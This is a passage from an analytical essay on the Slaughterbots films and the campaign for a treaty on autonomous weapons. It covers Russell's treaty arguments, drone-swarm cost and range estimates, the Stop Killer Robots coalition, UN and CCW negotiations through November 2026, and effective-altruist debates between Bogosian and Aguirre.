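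Russell answered the first objection by saying that a treaty only has to prevent mass production. He told Crowder that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but nobody mass-produces the weapons because the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps large quantities off the market. Under that treaty, chemical companies check who places large orders for certain ingredients. Drone manufacturers could do the same, and inspectors could look for secret factories. He contrasted this with the treaty on biological weapons, which has no comparable verification system.

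A serious problem with the comparison to chemical weapons is that an inspector can test a tank for nerve agent, but a human-piloted drone and one that chooses its own targets may differ only in their software. Russell and his co-authors used the Switchblade to show how easily a piloted weapon could become autonomous. If they are right, a country could build a million piloted drones without violating the treaty, then convert them in a crisis. A limit on all small armed drones would be much easier to enforce, but armies would be even less likely to accept it.

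*Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, rejects a ban and recommends developing and fielding the weapons lawfully. That might improve the American army's conduct but would do little about buyers who don't care about the law. Overall, Russell's argument for focusing on mass production is sound, and Scharre's doubts about what a ban can achieve remain mostly unanswered.

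Russell wasn't confident either, and in 2017 he put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even. He said a partial ban on anti-personnel weapons might be possible. In late 2019, he and other supporters of a ban met some of its opponents at Tegmark's house. They discussed banning only autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. A similar rule would prohibit the drones in the film but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell considered this better than nothing, but feared that it would lead people to accept machines deciding whom to kill, and that manufacturers would constantly push against the limit.

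### How large a catastrophe

Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, also examined the scenario and concluded that drone swarms alone are unlikely to be an existential risk. Maas and colleagues thought drone swarms were unlikely to cause even a global catastrophe in the near term.

Some rough arithmetic supports them. Russell estimates that a shipping container could hold a million drones. A forty-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres and carries roughly 27 tonnes, so each drone could take up only 67 cubic centimetres, a cube about four centimetres across, and weigh only 27 grams. A drone that small is just about conceivable, but its tiny battery would keep it flying for only minutes. A million of them released at a port wouldn't get far into the city. The attacker would first have to move them secretly to hundreds of places, which is much more work than typing a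 command and pressing "return", as Russell describes the attack. To reach Maas and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe, the attacker would have to do this in many cities at once. To threaten human survival, the drones would also have to reach people indoors and in the countryside.

A swarm might do more harm by starting or deciding a war. Breaking Defense describes a scenario in which China smuggles drones into the United States in shipping containers and uses them to kill federal employees at their homes the day before it invades Taiwan. The attack might kill far fewer than a million people, but a nuclear war could follow.

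Some critics complained that the film distracts people from self-improving AI, which they considered the real danger. Russell did want to draw attention away from Skynet, and he was pleased when news stories began to use pictures from the film instead of Terminators. A viewer could easily conclude that drones are the serious risk from AI and that loss of control is fiction. But the film is unlikely to have taken much money from research on advanced AI, since the institute spent several times more on research grants in 2018 than on all its outreach, though it is harder to tell how much attention the film diverted.

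### The 2021 sequel

The institute released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before a CCW review conference. The sequel shows a world in which any group can use the weapons against anyone it chooses, whereas the 2017 film concentrated on a new product and a wave of political killings. The Next Web's *‘Slaughterbots’ are a step away from your neighborhood* (2021) reported the same warning from campaigners, who expected AI weapons to spread from battlefields to city streets.

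The sequel also includes a remedy that follows the Red Cross's proposal for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. In its press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), the Future of Life Institute answered the old charge that its scenario was unrealistic by saying that slaughterbots had since "been used on the battlefield".

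### The scenario and the battlefield

That claim probably refers to the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate that carries about three pounds of explosive. A size limit based on the film's three-gram charge would not cover it. According to Russell, a 2021 UN report described how Kargu drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. He adds that they did so autonomously, but the words he quotes don't establish that, because "remotely engaged" could just as well describe an attack by a human operator. Someone who films a drone strike usually can't tell whether a pilot or the software chose the target. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what armies and manufacturers tell them, and both may have reasons to exaggerate or deny a drone's autonomy.

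Reports from Ukraine raise a similar question. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Ukraine regularly attacks Russian soldiers and equipment with small drone swarms. One pilot directs each swarm, and the drones coordinate with one another and can attack on their own. People authorize any killing before the drones set off. One Ukrainian officer said that soldiers choose the target and the drones do the rest. Under the usual definition, the drones are autonomous weapons if he meant that a person marks an area and the drones attack any soldiers they find there, but not if he meant that a person picks out a particular vehicle or trench, because the drones then don't select their own targets.

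Scharre gave a more cautious account to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization close to effective altruism, in October 2025. He said tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines in Ukraine, but people controlled most of them remotely, and the drones weren't really working together. Both accounts could be true if the coordinated swarms are a small fraction of all the drones.

The film was therefore right that small drones would become common weapons against people. But neither the Libyan nor the Ukrainian account confirms that a drone chose a person to kill without a human decision, and neither describes face recognition or a release of thousands of coordinated drones. Scharre thinks such swarms will probably arrive over the next several decades. He himself fears a "flash war", in which machines on both sides react to each other so fast that the fighting escalates before anyone can stop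 it.

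## The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the existential-risk community

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted the event in Geneva where *Slaughterbots* premiered in November 2017. By then, its members had been lobbying diplomats for more than four years, mostly for reasons unrelated to advanced AI. The campaign and the Future of Life Institute want much the same treaty, but they come from different movements, which affects what each would accept as a success.

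### Origins in the landmine movement

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012, according to its entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide. The next month, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and the coalition launched publicly in London in April 2013. Several of its founders, including Jody Williams, had worked on earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Williams shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

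The campaigners already had a method from the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could agree only to tighten their restrictions on anti-personnel mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997, and 122 states did. Norway used the same approach for cluster munitions a decade later. Both times, campaigners gathered evidence of harm to civilians, helped a group of willing governments write a strong treaty without waiting for the major powers, and relied on stigma to influence the countries that stayed out.

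The stigma has been weakening. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian invasion. If governments give up a ban on mines when they feel threatened, they may well give up a ban on autonomous drones, which are more useful.

The campaigners also lacked the victim testimony that had worked so well before. People who had lost legs to mines could tell ministers what had happened to them, but in 2013 nobody could identify a victim of an autonomous weapon. The evidence is still ambiguous. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) cites a UN finding that drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Some of those drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure covers all drone strikes and doesn't show how often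 software chose the target.

### Who runs the coalition

A steering committee of nine organizations guides Stop Killer Robots' policy and oversees its membership, grants, finance and staff. The campaign's *Annual Report 2024* lists the nine as Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace organization PAX, the British group Article 36, the Latin American network SEHLAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation and a group called PROTECTION. The last two replaced two members listed in the *Annual Report 2023*, a Japanese aid association and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

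None of these groups exists to reduce existential risk. ICRAC works on arms control, but its expertise is the closest to that of the existential-risk community, because its members include roboticists and philosophers of technology. Heather Roff, who spoke at the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, was a member.

The coalition had 274 member organizations in 71 countries by March 2025, up from 253 a year earlier. One of the newcomers was Avaaz, an online campaigning group with nearly 69 million members. The 2023 report lists eight coalition staff, one of whom had left by January 2024. The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 full-time employees, though most of the subjects they work on are unrelated to weapons.

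For more than a decade the coalition was not a legal entity. Mines Action Canada received its money and signed its contracts, and Human Rights Watch processed donations from the public. In 2024 the coalition became a non-profit association registered in Geneva, and an executive director has led it from there since January 2025.

### Who pays for it

Most of the coalition's money in both years came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which passed it to Mines Action Canada. The foundation is an umbrella body that manages giving for other donors, so its name on a grant doesn't identify the original donor. A private Japanese donor, United Peace International, paid for some outreach. Neither annual report mentions the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy or any other funder from the existential-risk community. Large direct gifts from them are therefore unlikely in those years, but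 one of them could have given through the Swiss foundation. The coalition knows it relies too heavily on one channel, and its stated priority for 2025 was to find more donors and secure multi-year funding.

Stop Killer Robots passes part of its funding on to its members in small grants. It awarded $224,900 between April 2023 and March 2024 and $232,280 in the following year. Each year's grants supported national projects in more than two dozen countries, as well as some regional and thematic work, so the average was less than $10,000 per country. The grants paid for activists to lobby members of parliament in Senegal and the Gambia, and for an event on Human Rights Day in Paraguay.

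There is a little evidence that the grants work. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria declared in November 2025 that they were ready to negotiate a treaty, and three of the four had received grant-funded projects in each of the previous two years. That could easily be a coincidence, since the coalition funds work in many places. India also had projects in both years, and Human Rights Watch had named it in 2021 as one of the four countries most responsible for blocking a treaty.

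This money is easy to overcount or undercount. The same dollar may appear in the accounts of the Swiss foundation, Mines Action Canada, the coalition and the member that receives a small grant, so adding up the accounts would count it four times. Counting only the coalition's budget would leave out what Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch spend on staff who work on autonomous weapons, which might be considerable.

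As part of its move to Geneva, the coalition planned to transfer its financial administration to the Swiss association during 2025 and have the association running independently by early 2026. The association's income in its first months could therefore include money that donors had earlier given to Mines Action Canada. Scaling up those months to a full year would probably overstate the coalition's income.

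### Two sets of reasons for one treaty

The coalition's central idea is *digital dehumanisation*, its term for reducing people to data that a machine then sorts and acts on. An autonomous weapon is the most extreme case because it kills people for matching a stored profile. Campaigners believe this violates human dignity even if the victim is an enemy soldier who can be legally killed under the laws of war.

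Sceptics reply that killing someone with an artillery shell doesn't respect the victim's dignity either. That is true, but somebody aimed the gun at those people, or at least that place, and a court can ask that person to justify the decision. With an autonomous weapon, the commander may not have known whom it would attack, and the programmer may not have known about the war. Campaigners call this the accountability problem. A government can partly solve it by making commanders legally responsible for whatever their weapons do, although punishing someone for a death they couldn't foresee seems unfair.

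The coalition is also concerned about discrimination. Recognition software often makes more mistakes about some groups than others, depending on its training data. In a weapon, those mistakes would kill people, although better data could make them rarer.

People who worry about existential risk usually focus on how many people autonomous weapons could kill, whether in a swarm attack or in a nuclear war that fast machines help to start. However dangerous drones turn out to be, a treaty on these weapons would also give diplomats practice and set a precedent for the treaties that governments may need on much more capable AI. The precedent could be a bad one, though, because more than a decade of talks in Geneva has mainly taught diplomats how easily one country can block an agreement on AI.

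All of these reasons support banning weapons like the drone in *Slaughterbots*. Both groups want a binding treaty that prohibits such weapons and keeps other autonomous weapons under human control. In June 2024 Morris Tidball-Binz, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended banning all anti-personnel autonomous weapons and any autonomous weapon that uses facial recognition.

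The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the existential-risk community differ over other machines. A police robot that patrols a border and gives electric shocks to anyone it classifies as a trespasser would not threaten humanity's survival, but it would be an example of what the coalition calls digital dehumanisation. The coalition's mission covers policing and border control as well as war, and its research team has argued against using the word "lethal" in the name of these weapons because it restricts scrutiny to armed conflict.

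By contrast, a ban on anti-personnel weapons wouldn't cover an uncrewed submarine that hunts submarines carrying nuclear missiles, because it targets vessels. The objection that autonomous weapons reduce people to data also applies to it only weakly. Yet for someone who fears nuclear war, it could be the most dangerous autonomous weapon, since a country that expects to lose its submarines has a reason to launch its missiles early.

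The difference also explains why a compromise like the ban on very small armed drones that Russell and others discussed in 2019 can look good to one group and bad to the other. The ban would deal with most of the danger from swarms but still allow larger machines to choose and kill people, which the coalition wants to outlaw.

In public, though, the two groups increasingly sound alike. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke of "existential dangers" in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the organization's joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots. The rest of the appeal gives familiar humanitarian reasons, such as unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability. Tegmark now stresses that the weapons "are killing innocent civilians". His colleague Anna Hehir stays closer to the institute's original concern. She told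 NPR, as Mother Jones reported, that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even make autonomous weapons.

### Targeting software and decision support

Some of the military AI that worries campaigners most isn't an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. According to Mother Jones, the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. When an officer approves each strike, the software counts as decision support. But an officer who goes through a long list of targets, spending a few seconds on each, exercises little judgement. Such a list also reduces people to data, which the coalition objects to.

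Stop Killer Robots was already moving in this direction before it adopted the new mission statement that appears in its *Annual Report 2025*. In June 2024, one of its researchers spoke on a panel about AI and automated warfare in Gaza. That year it also funded a Finnish member, the Committee of 100, which published a paper on military AI and an autonomous weapons arms race. Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme, describes in its *December 2025 E-News* (2025) how it connects its work on autonomous weapons with opposition to military AI generally and to AI in nuclear command systems.

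This brings part of the humanitarian movement closer to people who study global catastrophe, such as Maas and colleagues, who worry more about nuclear command than drone swarms.

Widening the campaign's proposed treaty to cover decision-support software would give reluctant governments another reason to delay. The landmine treaty succeeded partly because everyone knew what a landmine was and a government could destroy its stock. Decision support includes everything from a map that highlights vehicles to a program that recommends whom to bomb, and armies that would consider giving up killer robots won't give up all of that. Diplomats in Geneva have spent years on autonomous weapons alone and still haven't agreed to negotiate. A separate demand for rules on decision support therefore looks wiser.

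### Contacts with the Future of Life Institute

The two groups have cooperated since at least 2015, when the coalition welcomed the questions about weapons in the institute's research agenda. The 2017 premiere was their most visible joint event. In April 2019, campaigners from Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and WILPF, all then in the coalition, explained on the institute's podcast why they wanted a ban.

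They met again in Vienna in April 2024, at the largest intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons so far held outside the UN. The Austrian government invited Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, to give a keynote. Stop Killer Robots worked with Austria to get governments to attend, and 144 did. The coalition ran a forum beforehand for about 180 people, with Jody Williams among the speakers.

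AI researchers give the coalition expert support that its own members can't supply. Stop Killer Robots told a UN committee in 2025 that thousands of technology and AI experts supported the calls for a treaty, and its annual report for 2024 noted that Geoffrey Hinton, an early supporter of a ban, had won a Nobel Prize. Hinton is also one of the best-known scientists warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In return, the institute benefits from the coalition's members in countries where it has no staff, such as Togo and Paraguay.

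It is unclear whether the institute has ever formally belonged to the coalition. Neither annual report shows it on the steering committee, but it could have been an ordinary member, since the reports give the number of members without listing them all. In practice, the institute conducts its own diplomacy. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with the governments of Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) also lists the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former statesmen, as sponsors, but not Stop Killer Robots. Six months earlier, during the talks in Geneva, the coalition had held its own event, which UNODA listed as "Inflection Point at the CCW".

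The two groups can hold separate events and still have good relations. Governments sometimes listen to scientists but not activists, or to activists but not scientists, so having both make the case may be more useful than having only one. The serious criticism of the coalition's strategy from people concerned with existential risk has come from others, mainly Founders Pledge, whose researchers doubt that campaigning for a ban is a good use of donations.

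### Votes at the General Assembly

Campaigners had long wanted to take the subject of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly, where every country has a vote and no country has a veto. The Assembly usually votes on each disarmament resolution twice, once in its First Committee and again some weeks later in a full session called the plenary.

Stop Killer Robots lobbied representatives of 171 states before the first resolution on autonomous weapons, and celebrated the 164 votes it received in committee in late 2023. In the plenary that December, 152 states voted in favour, four voted against, and 11 abstained, according to Human Rights Watch. Most of the drop came from absences, as ten fewer countries took part. The plenary approved further resolutions with 166 votes in December 2024 and 164 in 2025. Plenary support therefore grew by 14 votes in the first year and then levelled off. Starting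 the series with the committee vote would obscure that growth.

In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favor. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States had voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024.

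Support for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, but the demands became stronger. In 2023, 164 states asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, for a report. A year later, states approved informal consultations and listed dangers including an arms race, escalation and the spread of the weapons to non-state groups, all of which the Future of Life Institute had been warning about since 2015. The 2026 resolution, which 163 states supported, called for negotiations. Winning that much support for negotiations is a greater achievement than winning it for a report, though General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

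### The rolling text

Meanwhile, the CCW's expert group was working on a draft called the rolling text, which its chair revised between sessions. The draft set out "elements" of a possible agreement because governments hadn't authorized the group to negotiate a treaty. Supporters of a treaty set out to show that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. By November 2025, 46 states had backed a joint statement saying so, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* The number passed 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, and WILPF credited a group of African states with part of the increase. Two years earlier, Stop Killer Robots had helped organize the first meeting of African governments on the subject, in Sierra Leone.

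By September the total was 76 states. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, or about 55 percent of its membership, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). They could have started negotiations under majority voting, but the consensus rule meant they had to persuade Russia and the United States, which used the last session to weaken the text.

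The deletions weaken both sets of arguments for a treaty. The final version omits ethical considerations and refers only to the laws of war instead of all international law. This leaves out human rights law, which governs what police may do, and with it much of the coalition's case about policing and borders. The final version also drops the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which are the properties AI safety researchers would most want an army to test.

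The removal of "design and development" may be the most important change, because rules that apply only to use would not prevent the mass production that Russell wanted a treaty to stop. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and the text does state that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

### The review conference of November 2026

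The CCW holds a review conference every five years. At the 2021 conference, governments agreed only to spend ten days considering proposals the following year. In 2023 they told the expert group to work on possible elements of an agreement until 2026. Guterres and the Red Cross had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026, so campaigners saw the review conference on 16–20 November that year as the last chance to come close to the deadline. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted states to negotiate a protocol within one year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed opening negotiations.

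Around 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, as it had in 2023, forcing the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Diplomats argued over a few words through the last night and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

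They agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument within two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding, so a treaty remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might view it less favorably. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told reporters the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

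Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Tegmark was harsher in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), describing an "empty agreement" that would prolong the talks for years.

Calling the new mandate "empty" is a little unfair, because producing an instrument is a more definite task than considering its possible elements, and two years is a short time for this forum. But the states that oppose binding rules kept their veto over whatever the group produces, and nothing in the mandate gives them a reason to stop using it.

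Tegmark urged frustrated governments to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". After the failure of 2021, Human Rights Watch had already recommended an independent process like the ones for landmines and cluster munitions. Another possibility is the General Assembly, which authorized the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. At least two of the coalition's staff worked on it, according to their biographies on the Stop Killer Robots website.

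For the coalition, this is a return to the method its founders know best. It is less suited to the aim of the institute's 2015 letter, because a treaty without the United States and Russia would not prevent the arms race the signatories feared. Such a treaty could still stop factories in member countries from making cheap anti-personnel drones for export, which would help keep weapons from reaching criminals and small armed groups, the danger Hehir describes. It would do much less to prevent a war between great powers that starts with their machines.

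## The argument among effective altruists over autonomous weapons

From 2017, effective altruists argued in public about whether work on autonomous weapons was useful, wasted or even harmful, while campaigners for a treaty took it for granted that the weapons deserved attention. Most of the argument took place on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, and on LessWrong, an older site whose readers have long worried about advanced AI. The EA Forum's topic page, *Autonomous weapon*, lists the subject under existential risk. The forum's most persistent sceptic, Kyle Bogosian, thought the weapons would probably do more good than harm.

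### Bogosian's case against campaigning

Bogosian posted *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* in 2017, soon after the company founders wrote to the UN. He had served in a field artillery unit. He disclosed that he had just started work on a research proposal for the Army Research Office, but said he had formed his opinions before then.

Campaigners say that nobody can be held responsible when a machine decides to kill. Bogosian replied that nobody in an artillery unit deliberates about a killing either. An observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates, and the gun crew follows orders. When innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander whose procedures were bad, and he expected it to fall likewise on engineers and programmers. A reader of one of his later posts doubted this, because the American use of cluster bombs in Laos and Agent Orange in Vietnam had led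 to no major trials. Bogosian answered that if armies already punish so few people, machines can hardly make things worse.

He also challenged the worry that governments will start more wars if they have no soldiers to lose. He pointed out that the same reasoning would count against body armour, medics, and remotely piloted vehicles, the last of which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover.

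Two years later he published a much longer review under his username, *On AI weapons* (kbog, 2019), which includes a simple test of this worry. If machines replaced every soldier and each war killed as many civilians as before, total deaths would rise only if wars became more than 1/*c* times as frequent, where *c* is the share of the dead who were civilians before the change. The number of wars would have to more than double if that share was half, or grow by more than a third if it was three-quarters. Bogosian thought even the smaller increase was unlikely.

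In Bogosian's own figures for recent wars, the civilian share ranges from 0.3% in the Falklands to around 80% in Kosovo, so the threshold depends heavily on the kind of war. The test also treats all wars as equally deadly, which is a bigger problem. A few extra wars could kill far more people than automation saves if one of them became nuclear. Bogosian accepted that fast machines could make a skirmish escalate more quickly, but he thought governments would find it easier to back down after losing machines, because they could buy replacements.

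He did worry about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. Soldiers and police had just helped force out Bolivia's president, but an autocrat whose weapons followed every order couldn't be forced out that way. He considered this problem more important and more neglected than accidents or moral dilemmas.

Bogosian concluded that efforts to oppose the weapons were unjustified, although he was unsure enough about the weapons' effects to think a neutral position reasonable. He also thought campaigning was itself harmful, because it mostly influenced engineers in Western democracies. Google, for example, had left Project Maven, which used AI to supply targeting data to the US military, after its employees protested. If campaigners slowed only one side, Russia and China would have less reason to sign a treaty.

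### Aguirre's three reasons

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued the opposite on both sites in 2020, in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*. He had the impression that many effective altruists were sceptical about the subject, but he hadn't seen their argument in writing and read Bogosian's posts only afterwards. The direct debate therefore took place in the comments, where a sceptic who refers to his own earlier post, and is almost certainly Bogosian, responded to Aguirre's claims one by one.

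Aguirre's first reason was that governing autonomous weapons would provide practice and set a precedent for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI). His second was that some of these weapons are scalable weapons of mass destruction. He also argued that autonomous weapons make war between great powers, including nuclear war, more likely. He was much less concerned about weapons that attack crewed vehicles than about weapons that hunt people, and he had no objection to automatic missile defences on ships.

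The reasons are independent, so a reader can reject one and accept the others. They also favour different policies, which caused some confusion in the discussion.

### The treaty as a rehearsal for AGI

If the first reason is sound, a donor hardly has to choose between the two causes, because money spent on a weapons treaty also helps reduce the risks from general AI.

Aguirre saw many parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. Both involve races between rivals, secretive governments, and systems that their owners can't fully predict. In both, the danger comes first from incompetent systems and later from competent ones. International bodies that discuss AI, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the questions of national power that would dominate a race to AGI. He thought autonomous weapons offered the easiest possible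 win, since AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race, the public disliked the weapons, and few companies yet profited from them.

The commenter doubted that it was easy, because defence companies could lobby for the weapons and governments would surely find it simpler to agree on civilian AI or supercomputing. Aguirre replied that an agreement on something like internet connectivity would prove little, because nobody cares about it. He wanted to show that states can agree about something that matters to their militaries.

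He is right about that, but it undermines his claim that the win would be easy. A ban is easy to win when armies don't much want the weapon, but such a ban is little evidence that they would give up one they do want. The commenter also predicted that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. The war in Ukraine has since given armies and manufacturers a strong interest in small armed drones, and the Geneva talks still haven't produced binding rules.

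They also disagreed about which earlier treaty to learn from. The commenter asked whether anyone had learned anything useful for AGI from the landmine ban. Aguirre preferred the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a model. This choice is worrying because the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. An AGI agreement that failed in the same way might be worse than none, since only the honest parties would slow down.

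A treaty on autonomous weapons would only partly prepare countries for an agreement on frontier AI. Diplomats and scientists from rival countries would get to know each other, and lawyers would have worked out what human control means in practice. But verification, which is probably the hardest part of either agreement, would work quite differently. Inspectors could count the specialized chips in the large data centres used to train frontier models, whereas they would have trouble telling an autonomous drone from a piloted one.

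A LessWrong reader thought it at least 30% likely that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services, and he didn't see why treaties about warfare were the right tool for that case. Aguirre agreed that work on autonomous weapons would be less relevant as a precedent if AGI developed mainly in the private sector, but he wanted to prepare for several possibilities. Private companies have built the most capable models so far, although governments are taking more interest in them.

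Even if everything transfers, the benefit to AGI governance is indirect, and the donor has to discount it twice. Take some invented numbers. A $1 million grant raises the chance of a weapons treaty by one percentage point, and such a treaty would raise the chance of a good agreement on AGI by two points. The grant then adds

$$0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$$

or 0.02 percentage points, to the chance of the AGI agreement. A donor who cares only about AGI should spend the million on AGI governance directly if that would add more than 0.02 points, which isn't a high bar. The indirect route looked better in 2020, when few governments were considering rules for general AI and there was less direct work to pay for.

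Aguirre wrote that if he had to choose, a sensible treaty on powerful AI was clearly more important than one on autonomous weapons, but he doubted that anyone faced such a choice. Diplomats may not, but a donor with a fixed budget does. People who already want a weapons treaty for its own sake can reasonably count the precedent it would set as an extra reason to support it, but that precedent is a poor reason to move money out of work on frontier AI.

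### The objection that nobody had shown a treaty would help

Readers on LessWrong were more hostile to the campaign than to Aguirre's worries about the weapons. One wanted to see a thoughtful proposal before any campaign began, and expected a campaign without one to do net harm. The proposal he had heard most about, keeping a human in the loop, seemed useless to him because a government could comply by paying someone to sit in an office and press "confirm" all day.

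Another reader complained that the Future of Life Institute wrote as if some law would obviously help. He argued that there might be no good rule to find, because laws and treaties have to be simple and still survive people who look for loopholes. He thought most regulation does more harm than good, and the institute's viral films gave him little confidence that anyone there had seriously asked how a treaty could backfire. In reply to the precedent argument, he said that if people who worry about AI push for a bad treaty on drones, governments and companies will trust them less when they ask for rules on AGI.

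Aguirre answered that armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever outsiders do, so a proposed treaty has to be better than that policy, which may be bad. He thought arms-control agreements were a fairer comparison than domestic regulation. He also reported that experts with very different views had come up with plenty of good ideas when the institute brought them together.

His first answer is correct, but it doesn't show that any particular treaty would improve matters. The critics' case also has gaps. Their examples of harmful regulation were bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration, which slows civilian research. It is hard to see what comparable benefit the world lost when states agreed not to blind soldiers with lasers.

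Since then the Red Cross has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, which is much more specific than "a human in the loop". This answers the complaint that there was no proposal, but not the second reader's main point, because nobody has estimated how many states would obey such a rule or what difference it would make if only some did.

A third reader thought autonomous weapons were inevitable and a ban could only delay them, because universities, farm-equipment makers and Amazon were all developing the navigation software that such weapons need. Aguirre replied, much as Russell had, that crude homemade versions matter far less than an open arms race between major militaries.

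### The $400 estimate

As early as 2017, a forum reader commenting on Bogosian's first post suggested that insect-sized drones might become the cheapest form of mass destruction. Bogosian replied that a bullet already kills someone for a quarter of a dollar. The reader answered that the main cost of shooting people is labour, which autonomous weapons reduce.

Aguirre built his definition on the same idea. For him, a weapon of mass destruction is one that lets a single person cause many deaths without an army's worth of support. He then estimated the price. A mass-produced drone might cost $100. If half of them succeed, that makes $200 a death, and he doubled it to pay for delivery:

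$$\frac{\$100}{0.5} \times 2 = \$400$$

At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. He considered this about as cost-effective as a nuclear strike on a large city and much cheaper to develop.

Maas and colleagues compared the $40 million with published estimates for nuclear weapons. An American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million, not counting the aircraft, and a Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs $48.5 million. Estimates for a North Korean warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. Maas and colleagues judged that on cost alone drone swarms might look worse than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. They also judged that some states might find swarms easier to get because swarms need no fissile material.

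They also doubted that anyone could buy enough drones for a global catastrophe in the next decade or so. Their evidence included a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over ten years. Later figures weaken this part of their argument. Business Insider's *Ukraine gives the US a sweet deal with one dead Russian soldier* (2024) reported Ukraine's claim that it could produce 4 million drones a year. Maas and colleagues set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths. On Aguirre's assumptions, that many deaths would take two million drones costing $400 million, which many governments could afford.

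Getting the drones to their victims is harder. The commenter on Aguirre's post wrote that $100 drones have a range of only about 100 metres, while consumer drones that fly one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. The 100-metre figure looks like the radio range of a toy, but the battery would set the limit for a drone that flies itself. At 20 kilometres an hour, the commenter's guess, a drone would cover about 1.7 kilometres in five minutes, enough to reach a large crowd in a dense city centre but not the rest of the city.

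His points about warning and shelter are stronger. The first explosions would alert everyone nearby, and news would spread by phone within minutes. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any time, and the others could take cover until the drones' batteries ran out. An attacker could use larger drones to break through walls, but those cost more.

This affects the cost estimate because Aguirre assumed that half the drones succeed, however many the attacker sends. The first drones might do that well against people in the open, but most of the rest will fail once the streets are empty. If each drone needs $500 worth of range and equipment and only one in ten kills someone, the same formula gives a cost of $10,000 per death, or $1 billion for 100,000 deaths.

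Aguirre called the commenter's analysis highly speculative. He said it assumed that attackers would make little technical progress and that governments would defend every soft target, and that the cost of doing so was itself a reason to avoid such a world. The commenter replied that if we assume attackers will improve their drones, we should also assume defenders will improve their defences. Neither of them had data. A state willing to spend $1 billion could probably carry out a horrifying attack on one city, but the $400 figure makes such an attack look much simpler than it would be.

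### Checking the estimate against Ukraine

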